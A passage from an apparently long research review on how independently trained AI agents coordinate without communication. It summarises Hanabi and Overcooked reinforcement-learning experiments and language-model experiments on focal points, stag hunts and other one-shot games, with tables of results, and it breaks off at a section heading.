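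For **common knowledge**, each system should correctly expect the other to meet the first two conditions, and should expect the other to expect this of it. A tester can ask each system to predict its partner's choice, and then to predict what its partner will predict. The tester can also vary the description of the partner, for example by calling it a copy, a system from another developer or a person. If one system changes its choice when told its partner is a stranger, while the partner keeps to its usual answer, they may fail to match even though they would have matched without that information. No test can cover the endless chain of expectations in the strict definition of common knowledge, but level-k theory suggests that people's choices depend on only the first few steps.

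## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike the people in those experiments, an agent that learns a game from scratch brings no culture with it. Experimenters can train as many such agents as their computing budget allows, changing one setting at a time. They can therefore study where conventions come from as well as what happens when they clash.

The usual test starts with one training program and several random seeds, so the runs differ only in matters of chance, such as the initial weights of the neural network. The experimenter pairs every agent with every other and records the average scores in a grid. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. Because the two seats in a game may differ, each pair plays both ways round:

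XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A in seat 1, B in seat 2) + J(B in seat 1, A in seat 2) ],

where J is the expected score. The test is lenient, since both agents come from the same code. Hu and colleagues treat it as a cheap first check, because agents that fail with another run of their own algorithm are unlikely to succeed with a different developer's agent or with a person.

### Hanabi

Researchers most often use Hanabi for this test, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in order. Each card on a stack scores a point, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token from a limited supply to give a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and identifies all the partner's cards that match it. The game ends early if the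 team misplays three cards.

Good teams get more from a hint than its literal content. If both players agree to name a card's colour only when the card is ready to play, "green" also means "play this". Agents trained by self-play invent such codes, which differ between training runs. In one pairing that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second card". The partner risks misplaying a card every time it receives the hint. Yet agents trained this way scored about 24 with their own training partners.

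In these 2020 experiments, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using three seeds for each of four network designs. The methods were a strong self-play algorithm alone and the same algorithm with other-play, an extra prediction task, or both. The prediction task trains an agent to guess whether its own cards are safe to play or discard. The last column leaves out the agent that coordinated worst.

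| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a forecaster can't use them to tell which agents will coordinate with strangers. The prediction task helped more than other-play did, probably because it encourages agents to act on what the hints literally reveal.

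Other-play shuffled the five colours in training, which stops an agent from giving each colour its own secret meaning. But one other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling can't remove this code, because the hint means the same thing whichever colour the agent names.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an agent trained with both additions and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first agent and ended 45% of games early through misplays, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the second. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in the ordinary test, cross-play with agents that differed from it only in seed, so a high score on that test does not guarantee a high score with people.

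### What an agent assumes about its partner

Other-play assumes the partner follows an equivalent strategy with different labels. Two later methods need no list of symmetries and start from a partner who moves at random. A longer version of the game with the light and the two animals shows how they differ.

Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely, and Bob does not. She can switch the light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game and take 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or he can decline to guess and take 1 point. Both players receive the total. Pairs trained by self-play use the light as a code and earn 10. If Alice and Bob come from separate runs, their codes are as likely to differ as to match, so they average 0. Showing Bob the animal earns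 7 with any partner who then names it.

An agent that learns the best response to a random partner never discovers this. Alice would expect Bob to choose at random even after seeing the animal, so showing it would earn her an average of (10 − 10 + 1)/3 − 3, or about −2.67 points. She ends the game for 1 point instead.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, solve this by separating the partner's past moves from its future ones. The agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them, but expects both players to follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on. It values a situation by

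V(h) = E[ V₁(s) | h, π₀ ],

where h is everything the agent has seen, s is a possible full state of the game, including what is hidden, and V₁(s) is the expected score from s onwards under π₁. If π₀ is random, Bob learns nothing from the light and takes 1 point when he sees it. But he does learn from seeing the animal, and Alice can count on him to use that information, so she shows it to him.

For a given π₀ and amount of randomness in the agent's choices, off-belief learning has only one result. The agent's beliefs about the past come from π₀ and so do not depend on what it is learning. One can therefore work out the best last move, then the move before it, and so on to the start. Two developers who share only the method and π₀ should end up with the same agent, apart from training errors. In Hanabi, a policy that relies only on the literal content of hints scores 20.92, so conventions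 add roughly three or four points. To recover some of these points, developers can repeat the process with π₁ in place of π₀. The agent then assumes that its partner gave useful hints instead of random ones. The policy at any one level need not be an equilibrium, so a forecaster who considered only equilibria could miss it.

K-level training applies the level-k theory of human play, with a partner that plays at random as level 0. Early attempts failed in Hanabi, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, made the method work by training all the levels at once. In their best version, an additional agent learns the best response to a mixture of all the levels. They compared the methods in cross-play and in games with a bot trained to imitate people's moves in about 209,000 online games.

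| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.00 |
| K-level, one level after another | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| K-level with a best response to all levels | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

When levels are trained one after another, each level can exploit quirks of the level below. A level-5 agent trained this way averaged 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had learned from, but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. When the levels trained together, the averages were 23.47 with the agent's own training partner and 23.16 with partners from other runs. An agent whose partner keeps changing sees more situations. The partner's moves also carry less hidden information, so the agent has to rely more on what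 hints literally reveal.

Other-play's low score in the last column shows a limit of cross-play tests. Cui and colleagues describe an other-play agent that almost always pointed out playable cards by rank. When they trained another agent to prefer colour hints, other-play agents averaged only 4.05 with it, while off-belief agents averaged 21.78. Separate runs of one algorithm can produce agents with the same arbitrary habit, and testing those agents only with each other won't reveal that other agents don't share it.

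### Failures that are not about conventions

Two agents can also fail to coordinate because one of them reaches a position it has never seen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees an animal and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights a numbered bulb, and whether its number is even or odd shows which animal she saw. Bob can read this signal without any prior agreement with Alice. But agents trained by self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that the Alice he trained with tended to light.

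Gessler and colleagues suspected the same problem in Overcooked, a popular test in which two cooks share a small kitchen and deliver soup. Both cooks can see everything, so neither needs to send signals. The researchers trained twenty agents, each only with itself. Ten trained in the usual way, and the other ten began some games from positions recorded in cross-play. In two of the five kitchens, the agents trained in the usual way already coordinated well with partners they had not trained with. The table gives the average scores in the other three.

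| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play with added positions | Cross-play with added positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar positions explain most of the failures. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 points to 8. In the other two kitchens, the agents still scored about a quarter less with strangers than with their training partners, so incompatible habits may account for part of the gap there.

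Their new version, OvercookedV2, requires communication. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and in some kitchens only one of them can see which recipe to make. In a simple kitchen where that cook can give up points to show the recipe to the other, self-play agents averaged 154 with their training partners and −55 with strangers, since delivering the wrong dish loses points. Adding positions raised the score with strangers only to −17, and other-play raised it to 4. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent against a varied group of self-play agents and earlier versions of them, did best with strangers in this kitchen, scoring 46. But it scored only 64 in self-play, so the gap between its two scores is small mainly because it plays poorly with everyone.

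In other kitchens, the informed cook cannot show its partner the recipe, but both cooks find out whether a delivery was correct. Two strangers could use this feedback to work out a code during the game. None of the methods tested so far did this well, but a forecaster who knows only an agent's opening strategy may underestimate a partner that can learn within a game.

### How training settings change the convention

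The entropy bonus, the small reward for unpredictability in many training algorithms, can matter more than the choice between specialised methods. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) explain why in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, using a game in which two players each choose one of three actions. Both earn 2 if they match on the first or second action, and both lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third action, both earn 1.

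With a small bonus, the agents in each training run settle on either the first or the second action, so agents from different runs earn an average of 0 when paired. With a large bonus, both players stay close to random during training. Against such a partner, the first action earns an average of (2 − 2 + 1)/3, or 1/3, while the third always earns 1. Agents in every run therefore learn to rate the third action highest. After training, the developer makes each agent always choose its highest-rated action, so any two agents earn 1.

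A large enough bonus thus makes an agent behave rather like someone choosing the best response to a random partner, which is also how risk dominance works in a symmetric two-by-two game. The bonus therefore has the same weakness. If the penalty for showing Bob the animal is 8 points instead of 3, showing it still earns 2, more than the 1 point for ending the game. But Alice can no longer rely enough on a half-random Bob, so she ends the game. The bonus would also fail in the lever game, because the 0.9 lever is the worst choice against a random partner.

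Forkel and colleagues prove that, with a large enough bonus, training reaches the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof covers an idealised form of training with exact, continuous updates and a separate policy entry for every situation. They also claimed the result for ordinary training with noisy steps, but withdrew that claim after finding a mistake in the proof. They still believe the claim is true.

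The Hanabi results show how much the setting matters. The higher bonus below is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five.

| Players | Self-play, bonus 0.01 | Cross-play, bonus 0.01 | Self-play, higher bonus | Cross-play, higher bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

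A standard algorithm with one number changed slightly outperformed off-belief learning, which averaged 24.30 in the two-player game when agents from different runs were paired. These figures come from only four or five runs per setting, but the differences between the two bonuses are far too large to be chance.

Agents whose neural networks have no memory, and so see only the latest position, needed a much larger bonus than agents with memory. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory has to convey more with each signal, which pushes it towards specialised codes. Agents trained with different bonuses coordinated almost perfectly if both bonuses were high and close to each other, so developers need not agree on an exact number. But the method failed in Yokai, another cooperative game, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that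 the agents could no longer play well.

Muglich and colleagues took agents trained in several different ways and modified their finished policies to treat symmetric situations alike. They report that the agents coordinated better after this change.

Real developers would also write their own code, whereas most of these tests use a single program. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this matters by building 22 versions of other-play for Yokai. The versions differed in details such as network design, initial weights and how quickly the learning rate fell. The researchers discarded the 11 versions that played badly even in self-play. Agents from the remaining versions averaged 4.89 with others from the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions.

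This suggests that a forecaster who knows the algorithm may not need to know every detail of the code. But one team wrote all the versions and tested only one algorithm in one game, so versions written by independent teams might differ more. Chance could still matter within a version, since three of the eight runs of one version produced noticeably weaker agents.

### Learning to hunt stag

In all these games, the players share a score. In a stag hunt, each player has a separate payoff, and the players can settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both. Hu and colleagues cite work by Peysakhovich and Lerer, first circulated in 2017, which found that prosocial learners, which count their partner's reward as well as their own, solve stag hunts better than selfish ones.

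The behaviour of the simple learners described earlier may explain this. A selfish learner moved towards stag only if its partner hunted stag with probability above 2/3. For a prosocial learner, which values the total payoff, the threshold is 1/6, as it was for the policy trained on the average payoff of its two copies. Making one of the two learners prosocial can be enough for both to learn to hunt stag. If both start by hunting stag with probability 1/2 and learn at the same speed, the prosocial learner's probability soon rises above 2/3, and the selfish learner then moves towards stag too.

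Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, studied pairs of learners that maximise expected payoff and simulated people averse to losses. Their stag hunt pays each player 3 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 2. Neither equilibrium is risk dominant, because a player who deviates alone loses 1 at either, although the paper describes the game as a conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance. This game therefore can't show which criterion the learners follow when the two conflict.

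One type of simulated person in this study does not learn. It reads the payoff table and assumes that its partner will respond as well as possible to whatever it chooses.

| Game | What each such player chooses | Result when two of them meet |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Stag | Both get 3 |
| Battle of the sexes | Its own favourite | They miss each other |
| Chicken | Straight on | They crash, and each loses 10 |

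Each player acts as if the other will follow its lead, which works only when both prefer the same outcome. A forecaster who had watched them play only the stag hunt might therefore mistake them for excellent coordinators.

The learning agents in this study played together for 50,000 steps, so their final behaviour shows what a pair settles into rather than how agents play when they first meet. Testing a first meeting would require pairing agents that had trained with different partners and letting them play without further learning.

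### From blank agents to agents with a past

Experimenters can find out what causes a convention by changing one thing in an agent's training and running the training again. Cui and colleagues trained their colour-hinting agent by rewarding colour hints early in training, and the agent kept giving them after the extra reward ended. Experimenters cannot study people this way, because they cannot raise the same person twice to see whether an early reward changes how that person coordinates as an adult.

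The results are harder to apply to agents that learned about the world before they learned the game. A Hanabi agent begins training with no equivalent of Christmas Day or Grand Central Terminal, and zero-shot coordination rules out shared names. An agent that has read millions of human texts might find some signals natural from the start, whatever its random seed. Scores with the bot that imitates people give a small indication of how much such a background matters. The k-level agents with the best response averaged 23.29 with each other but 16.59 with this bot. Some of that loss may reflect weaker play by the bot, but some probably comes from human habits that the agents had never encountered.

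## Experiments with language models on standard one-shot games

Unlike the Hanabi agents, language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing before they first play a game. They also receive the game in words, including the names of the options. They can therefore use focal points if the same options stand out to each of them. But models can also respond to which option is listed first, a cue that people mostly ignore.

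### Focal points in language models

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa, Wooldridge and Kraus gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were again to pick, guess or coordinate. For guessing and coordinating, the prompt described the partner as "another LLM" (large language model). The main results cover seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss families. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options.

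The table gives the normalised coordination index, which averages 1 for random answers. The Llama and Qwen figures each combine the answers of the large models in that family.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
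| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When people simply picked an answer, they matched little more often than chance. When they tried to coordinate, their index rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. The models' index was already about 2 when they simply picked, and it rose by at most 0.29 when they tried to coordinate. So the models matched mainly because they already had similar habits, whereas people matched because they changed their answers to suit a partner.

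Similar habits help less when the partner comes from another family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of all seven models, the models still did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse in Nottingham. The pooled figures probably overstate how well models from different families would coordinate, because if each model contributed equally, about one pair in seven consists of two answers from the same model, and about a third of pairs come from the same family.

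The shuffling also leaves some of the effect of option order in the scores. If a model always chose the first of five options, two of its answers would match whenever they came from the same order, which happens about a third of the time. If the three orders are independent, answers from different orders would match one time in five. The model's index would then average about 2.3, higher than people achieved in either city, even though its choices did not depend on what the options were.

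When people in Nottingham had to coordinate on one of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most chose Florida. Some models instead tended to choose whichever option came first, often on the grounds that another language model would do the same. This works only if both models see the options in the same order.

Another question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People trying to match mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, a focal point that few people would notice. When the options were five prizes, people converged on money, for an index of 4.33. The models more often chose chocolate, and their index was slightly lower when they tried to coordinate (2.71) than when they simply picked (2.80).

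Aharon and colleagues also compared the features of the options that people and one model, GPT-oss-120B, chose. In Nottingham, the model concentrated its choices on central options, which have the other options arranged evenly around them, as Wednesday does among the working days. People there used a wider range of features. The researchers think the model's preference partly explains why the models did worse in Nottingham. In Amsterdam, however, the same model spread its choices more evenly.

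### Prompts, reasoning and human partners

Adding a few sentences to the prompt changed the results considerably. This "culture" prompt told the model that it came from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a person from the same city, and that it should choose what both of them would like. It raised Qwen's coordination index from 1.92 to 2.80 in Amsterdam and from 2.14 to 2.31 in Nottingham. When the models had to agree on a time of the week, nearly all of them chose Saturday night, as people had, and the index reached 4.74 out of a possible 5.

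But the prompt both changed the partner from a language model to a person and introduced the shared culture, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. The prompt also didn't help with the five places. Another prompt, which recommended the option most different from the rest, led the models to favour Ontario, the only place outside the United States. With that prompt, the models' index on the coordination version of the question was 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88, but a person who chose Florida would still have failed to match a model that chose Ontario.

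More reasoning did not reliably improve coordination. GPT-oss, which has low, medium and high reasoning settings, sometimes coordinated less well at the higher ones. It often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option in the shuffled list anyway. With the culture prompt and high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, won the league that year. Such a reason does little to help coordination if the partner is unlikely to think of it.

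Reasoning about the partner may work better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which the model predicts the other player's move before choosing its own. The method significantly improved coordination in a game like the battle of the sexes. The two findings are compatible because the reasoning setting controls how much a model reasons, while this method controls what it reasons about.

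To see how well models would coordinate with people, Aharon and colleagues drew 50 answers from a mixture of human and GPT-oss-120B answers and compared their index with that of 50 human answers. The table shows the change in the index for the coordination instruction.

| Prompt for the model | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| With the culture prompt | −0.09 | −0.49 |

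In an evenly mixed group, half the pairs are still two people or two answers from the model, so a person paired with the model would match less often than the group's index implies.

The models were better partners in the Bargaining Table, a game where the players' interests partly conflict. Two players each have a square on a 9 × 9 board, with several discs of different values scattered around it. Each player privately assigns every disc to one of the two players. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. Any division both players agree on is an equilibrium, so a board with five discs has 2⁵ = 32 equilibria.

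On one board, two discs worth 3 points each are closer to Blue, and three discs worth 3, 1 and 2 are closer to Yellow. If both players give each disc to whoever is closer, each gets 6 points. If both claim every disc, they disagree about all 12 points and each loses 2.4. Closeness thus works as a focal point, although it isn't in the rules.

The researchers paired GPT-oss with the recorded choices of 93 university students. The totals below are the sum of both players' payoffs over ten boards. Rows with two figures have one for each seat.

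| The student's partner | Joint payoff |
|---|---|
| Another student | 51 |
| GPT-oss | 61 or 61 |
| A program that assigns each disc to the closer player | 66 or 76 |
| A program that claims every disc | 26 or 30 |

GPT-oss earned more when paired with students than students earned when paired with each other, and it played much like the program that relied on closeness. Using the larger of the two GPT-oss models mainly benefited the student. With the basic prompt, switching from the smaller model to the larger one raised the student's average payoff from 18.8 to 32.0, while the model's average payoff stayed at about 28.5. A higher reasoning setting again made little difference.

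### Copies that know they are copies

A model should be able to predict a partner most easily when both are the same model. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told each of thirteen models that its partner was a copy of itself. Two were hosted models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and eleven were open-weight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The copies saw a payoff table, played once and could not communicate. Each gave a probability for every action, and the researchers used these probabilities to calculate the expected joint payoff, a.

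They compared this with three other joint payoffs, namely the best possible outcome, O, the worst possible outcome, W, and the worst symmetric equilibrium, N. The score is

s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N, and

s = (a − N) / (N − W) if a is below N.

The score is 1 for the best outcome, 0 for the equilibrium baseline and −1 for the worst outcome. Suppose two copies play a battle of the sexes in which each player gets 3 for meeting at its own favourite, 2 for meeting at the other's favourite and nothing if they don't meet. In the mixed equilibrium, each gets 1.2 on average, so the joint baseline N is 2.4. The best joint payoff is 5 and the worst is 0. Copies that meet score 1, and copies that each go to their own favourite score −1. If both toss a coin, their joint payoff averages 2.5 and they score about 0.04.

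Copies can score above 0 while still playing an equilibrium. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, so a score of 1 here only means that the copies reached a better equilibrium than the baseline. Copies that coordinate perfectly can also score 0. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, both hunting hare is the worst symmetric equilibrium, so copies that reliably hunt hare score 0.

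The models generally did well when they needed to match. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, including simple coordination and the stag hunt. Two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored nearly as high as the hosted models in simple coordination and 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt. Scores did not fall much as the number of actions rose from two to ten, and larger open-weight models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

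When the copies needed to choose different actions, several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. In Chicken, where only one driver should swerve, most open-weight models scored close to 0. Some also scored far below 0 in the battle of the sexes, including Gemma 4 e4B, which scored −0.88.

### When identical reasoning helps

Two copies that receive the same prompt have the same probability p of choosing the first of two actions. If they choose independently, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)² and differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

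| p | Copies choose the same action | Copies choose different actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any shared preference for one action helps the copies match but makes it harder for them to differ. With identical prompts, they can't choose different actions more than half the time, however well they reason. Sinishaw's team explains the copies' poor results in games where they need to differ similarly, arguing that they had no signal or player number to tell them apart.

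That explanation does not fit the hosted models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the game that rewards different actions, which would be impossible for copies with identical prompts. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and these names would be enough to distinguish them. If both copies follow the rule "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 takes the second", they choose different actions even though they reason identically.

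The same idea explains how copies can succeed or fail in the battle of the sexes. If both follow the rule "choose my own favourite", they always choose different options, but if both follow "choose Player 1's favourite", they always choose the same one. Copies therefore need a rule that refers to the roles by name and not to "me" and "you". "Choose Player 2's favourite" would work equally well, as long as both copies used it.

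Coordination was much harder in another set of games, where four to six copies formed two teams of interchangeable players. The researchers tested only the open-weight models in these games, to save money. In a coordination game where both teams did best if similar shares of their members chose each action, the highest score was 0.13 with two actions, and most models scored below 0. Adding a third action lowered Gemma 4 e4B's score from 0.13 to −0.12. The models did better when each team needed a certain number of members to choose a particular action. All eleven scored above 0 with two actions, but most of that advantage also disappeared with three.

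The researchers suggest that the number of possible combinations is the cause. Three interchangeable players can divide between two actions in four ways, and among three actions in ten. These games also had only eight or nine trials each, and the stronger hosted models might have done better.

### The same games as realistic stories

In practice, models rarely receive a payoff table, so *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns risks from a public database into 1,535 stories, each with the structure of a simple game. In one coordination game, for example, two hospitals must choose the same data standard, Alpha or Beta. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories, which are about 300 words per player and describe the consequences without numbers. Two human annotators read 30 of them and agreed on the type of game in 26.

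Fifteen models each chose an action for both players in separate conversations, and the researchers combined the two answers. The main results are therefore for two copies of the same model. The models weren't told which model their partner was, so the same answers also show how different models would have done together. The table gives the average share of cases with the highest total payoff, followed by the change in percentage points when the two answers came from different models.

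| Game | Best joint outcome | Two copies | Change with different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple coordination | Same option | 80% | −8 |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag | 57% | −7 |
| Chicken | Usually both swerve | 77% | −1 |
| Battle of the sexes | Same option | 47% | +6 |

In the battle of the sexes, the copies did slightly worse than if each had tossed a coin. Their match rate ranged from 23% for GPT-5 Nano to 68% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Different models did better together, which Cobben and colleagues attribute to broken symmetry, because copies often both insist on their own favourites. If two copies each insist with probability 0.9, they match with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If one model insists with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, they match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So a different model can be a better partner than a copy, which is the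 opposite of what happens in simple coordination.

The results for the stag hunt varied even more between models. Two copies of Gemini 3 Flash both hunted stag 85% of the time, as did two copies of Qwen3 8B, but two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast did so only 20% of the time. On average, 76% of the outcomes were equilibria. Both copies hunted stag in about 57% of games, so both must have hunted hare in about 19%. In the remaining 24%, usually one copy hunted stag and the other hunted hare. A forecaster who assumed that all models play it safe by hunting hare, or that all hunt stag for the best outcome, would often have been wrong.

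In Chicken, both drivers usually swerved, and only 13% of outcomes were the predicted equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. But this restraint depended on what each model expected the other to do. In a further test with six models, both players were told that the other had announced it would swerve. Many models then went straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 26%. Crashes rose to 38% when both were told that the other had signed a binding contract to swerve. Each model responded sensibly to what it was told, but neither player knew that the other had received the same kind of message.

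### Option order and wording

Much of the models' success in simple coordination came from their tendency to choose the first-listed option. In a version that showed the payoffs as numbers, the models matched about 85% of the time with the options in their usual order. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options, the rate fell by 10.5 percentage points on average. It fell by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but by 21 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-4o's rate fell from 69% to 52%, about the same as tossing a coin.

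A small loss doesn't show that a model pays attention to what the options mean. In the hospital story, Claude 4.5 Sonnet looked for what it called a Schelling point and chose Alpha because it came first in both the alphabet and the story. Shuffling removes only the second reason. Two models could still coordinate on Alpha by following the alphabet, but that would not help them choose between two options without such names.

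Replacing each story with a bare payoff table, with the options called "Action A" and "Action B", helped the models match in simple coordination but generally hurt them in the battle of the sexes. In simple coordination, 13 of the 14 models the researchers could still test then matched at least 95% of the time. In the battle of the sexes, the average match rate fell by 23 percentage points, and that of Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 68% to 11%. At least one model improved there, with Llama 3.2 3B rising from 37% to about 94%. The bare labels gave the models an obvious rule when both players wanted the same thing, but when the players wanted different things, the payoffs seem to have led most models to choose their own favourite.

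*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes a way to separate the influence of labels from that of payoffs. It uses a battle of the sexes in which meeting at A pays the players 10 and 7, and meeting at B pays them 7 and 10. A second version swaps these payoffs. A model that chooses A in both versions is following the label, while a model that switches is following the payoffs. Two models that follow the label would coordinate in both versions, and two that pursue their own payoffs would fail in both.

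### Comparing the designs

The studies all use standard games that players face once, but they differ in several ways that affect how often models match.

| | *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* | Sinishaw and colleagues | Cobben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the game | Short list of named options | Payoff table | Story without numbers |
| Partner, as described to the model | Another language model | The same model | The other party in the story |
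| Option order | Three random orders | Rotated labels | Fixed, with a separate shuffling test |
| Temperature | Each model's default | 0.7 in two-player games, except for GPT-5.6 | 1, or 0.7 for Qwen models |
| Answers compared | Within families and across seven models | Copies | Copies, then different models |

Rotating or shuffling the options simulates a real first meeting only if the two players can see different orders. Software agents built by different companies may well receive the same options in different orders, so tests that show both players the same order will tend to overstate how well they coordinate.

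Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Suppose a model chooses A over B with probability 0.8 at a temperature of 1. Two copies with the same prompt then match 68% of the time. At a temperature of 0, a model always takes its most likely answer, so both copies choose A and match every time. In a game that rewards different actions, the same change lowers their success rate from 32% to 0. A developer could therefore change how often two agents coordinate without retraining either.

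Randomness was fairly modest in the stories. Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five times on 278 scenarios, and on average 92% of the results agreed with the most common outcome for that scenario. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between models and between scenarios. The models in this study and in the focal-point study are mostly from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could behave differently still, because the tested models differed so much from one another.

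None of the three studies varied only the description of the partner. The 47% match rate in the battle of the sexes comes from copies that were not told they were copies, so it cannot be compared directly with the scores of copies that were told.

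## Experiments with language models that have no convention to rely on

The language models in the previous section often matched by using something both players had, such as the alphabet or the order of a list. In other games, several conventions look equally natural, so a player cannot tell which one a stranger will follow. Hayler and colleagues tested models on nine small games of this kind. Five of the games contain a safe option that works without a convention, so a model that notices the difficulty can choose that option instead of guessing.

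### Agents that play and agents that write programs

A text agent is a language model that receives the rules, its role and the history of the game so far, and chooses one move at a time. A code agent is a language model that receives only the rules and writes a Python program for each role, which then plays without further input from the model. The models were told in their prompts that agents would be judged by how well they did with independently produced partners, so they had no reason to expect a familiar partner.

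To limit costs, the researchers ran only two text agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, through all nine games, each paired with itself. These two models, along with Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, also wrote the programs. A program can play both roles, or be paired with one that the same model wrote separately or one by a different model. The table shows how often a pair's total was at or below the threshold for failure, which is 0 points in Cat and Dog.

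| Game | What the players must do | Grok with itself | GPT-5.2 with itself | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal which of two animals one player sees | 53% | 9% | 51% |
| Ad-hoc conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar game, with levers for animals and shapes for signals | 4% | 16% | 39% |
| Ad-hoc conventions, permuted | The same, but the sender doesn't know which shape each button shows | 8% | 14% | 28% |
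| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card through a choice of action, with one best code | 23% | 10% | 31% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, with two equally good codes | 21% | 20% | 3% |
| Brittle bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Narrow tunnel | Swap ends through a gap that fits one player | 0% | 2% | 17% |
| Matrix game | Pick a row and a column that meet in a winning cell | 34% | 22% | 7% |
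| Permuted levers | Pull the same one of five levers, each player with a private numbering | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Many of the failures between programs came from sensible rules that clashed. For the tunnel, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a rule that the player heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote a rule that the player heading right goes first. If Claude's program heads right and GPT's heads left, both wait. If the directions are reversed, both try to enter the gap and block each other.

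### The Cat and Dog game

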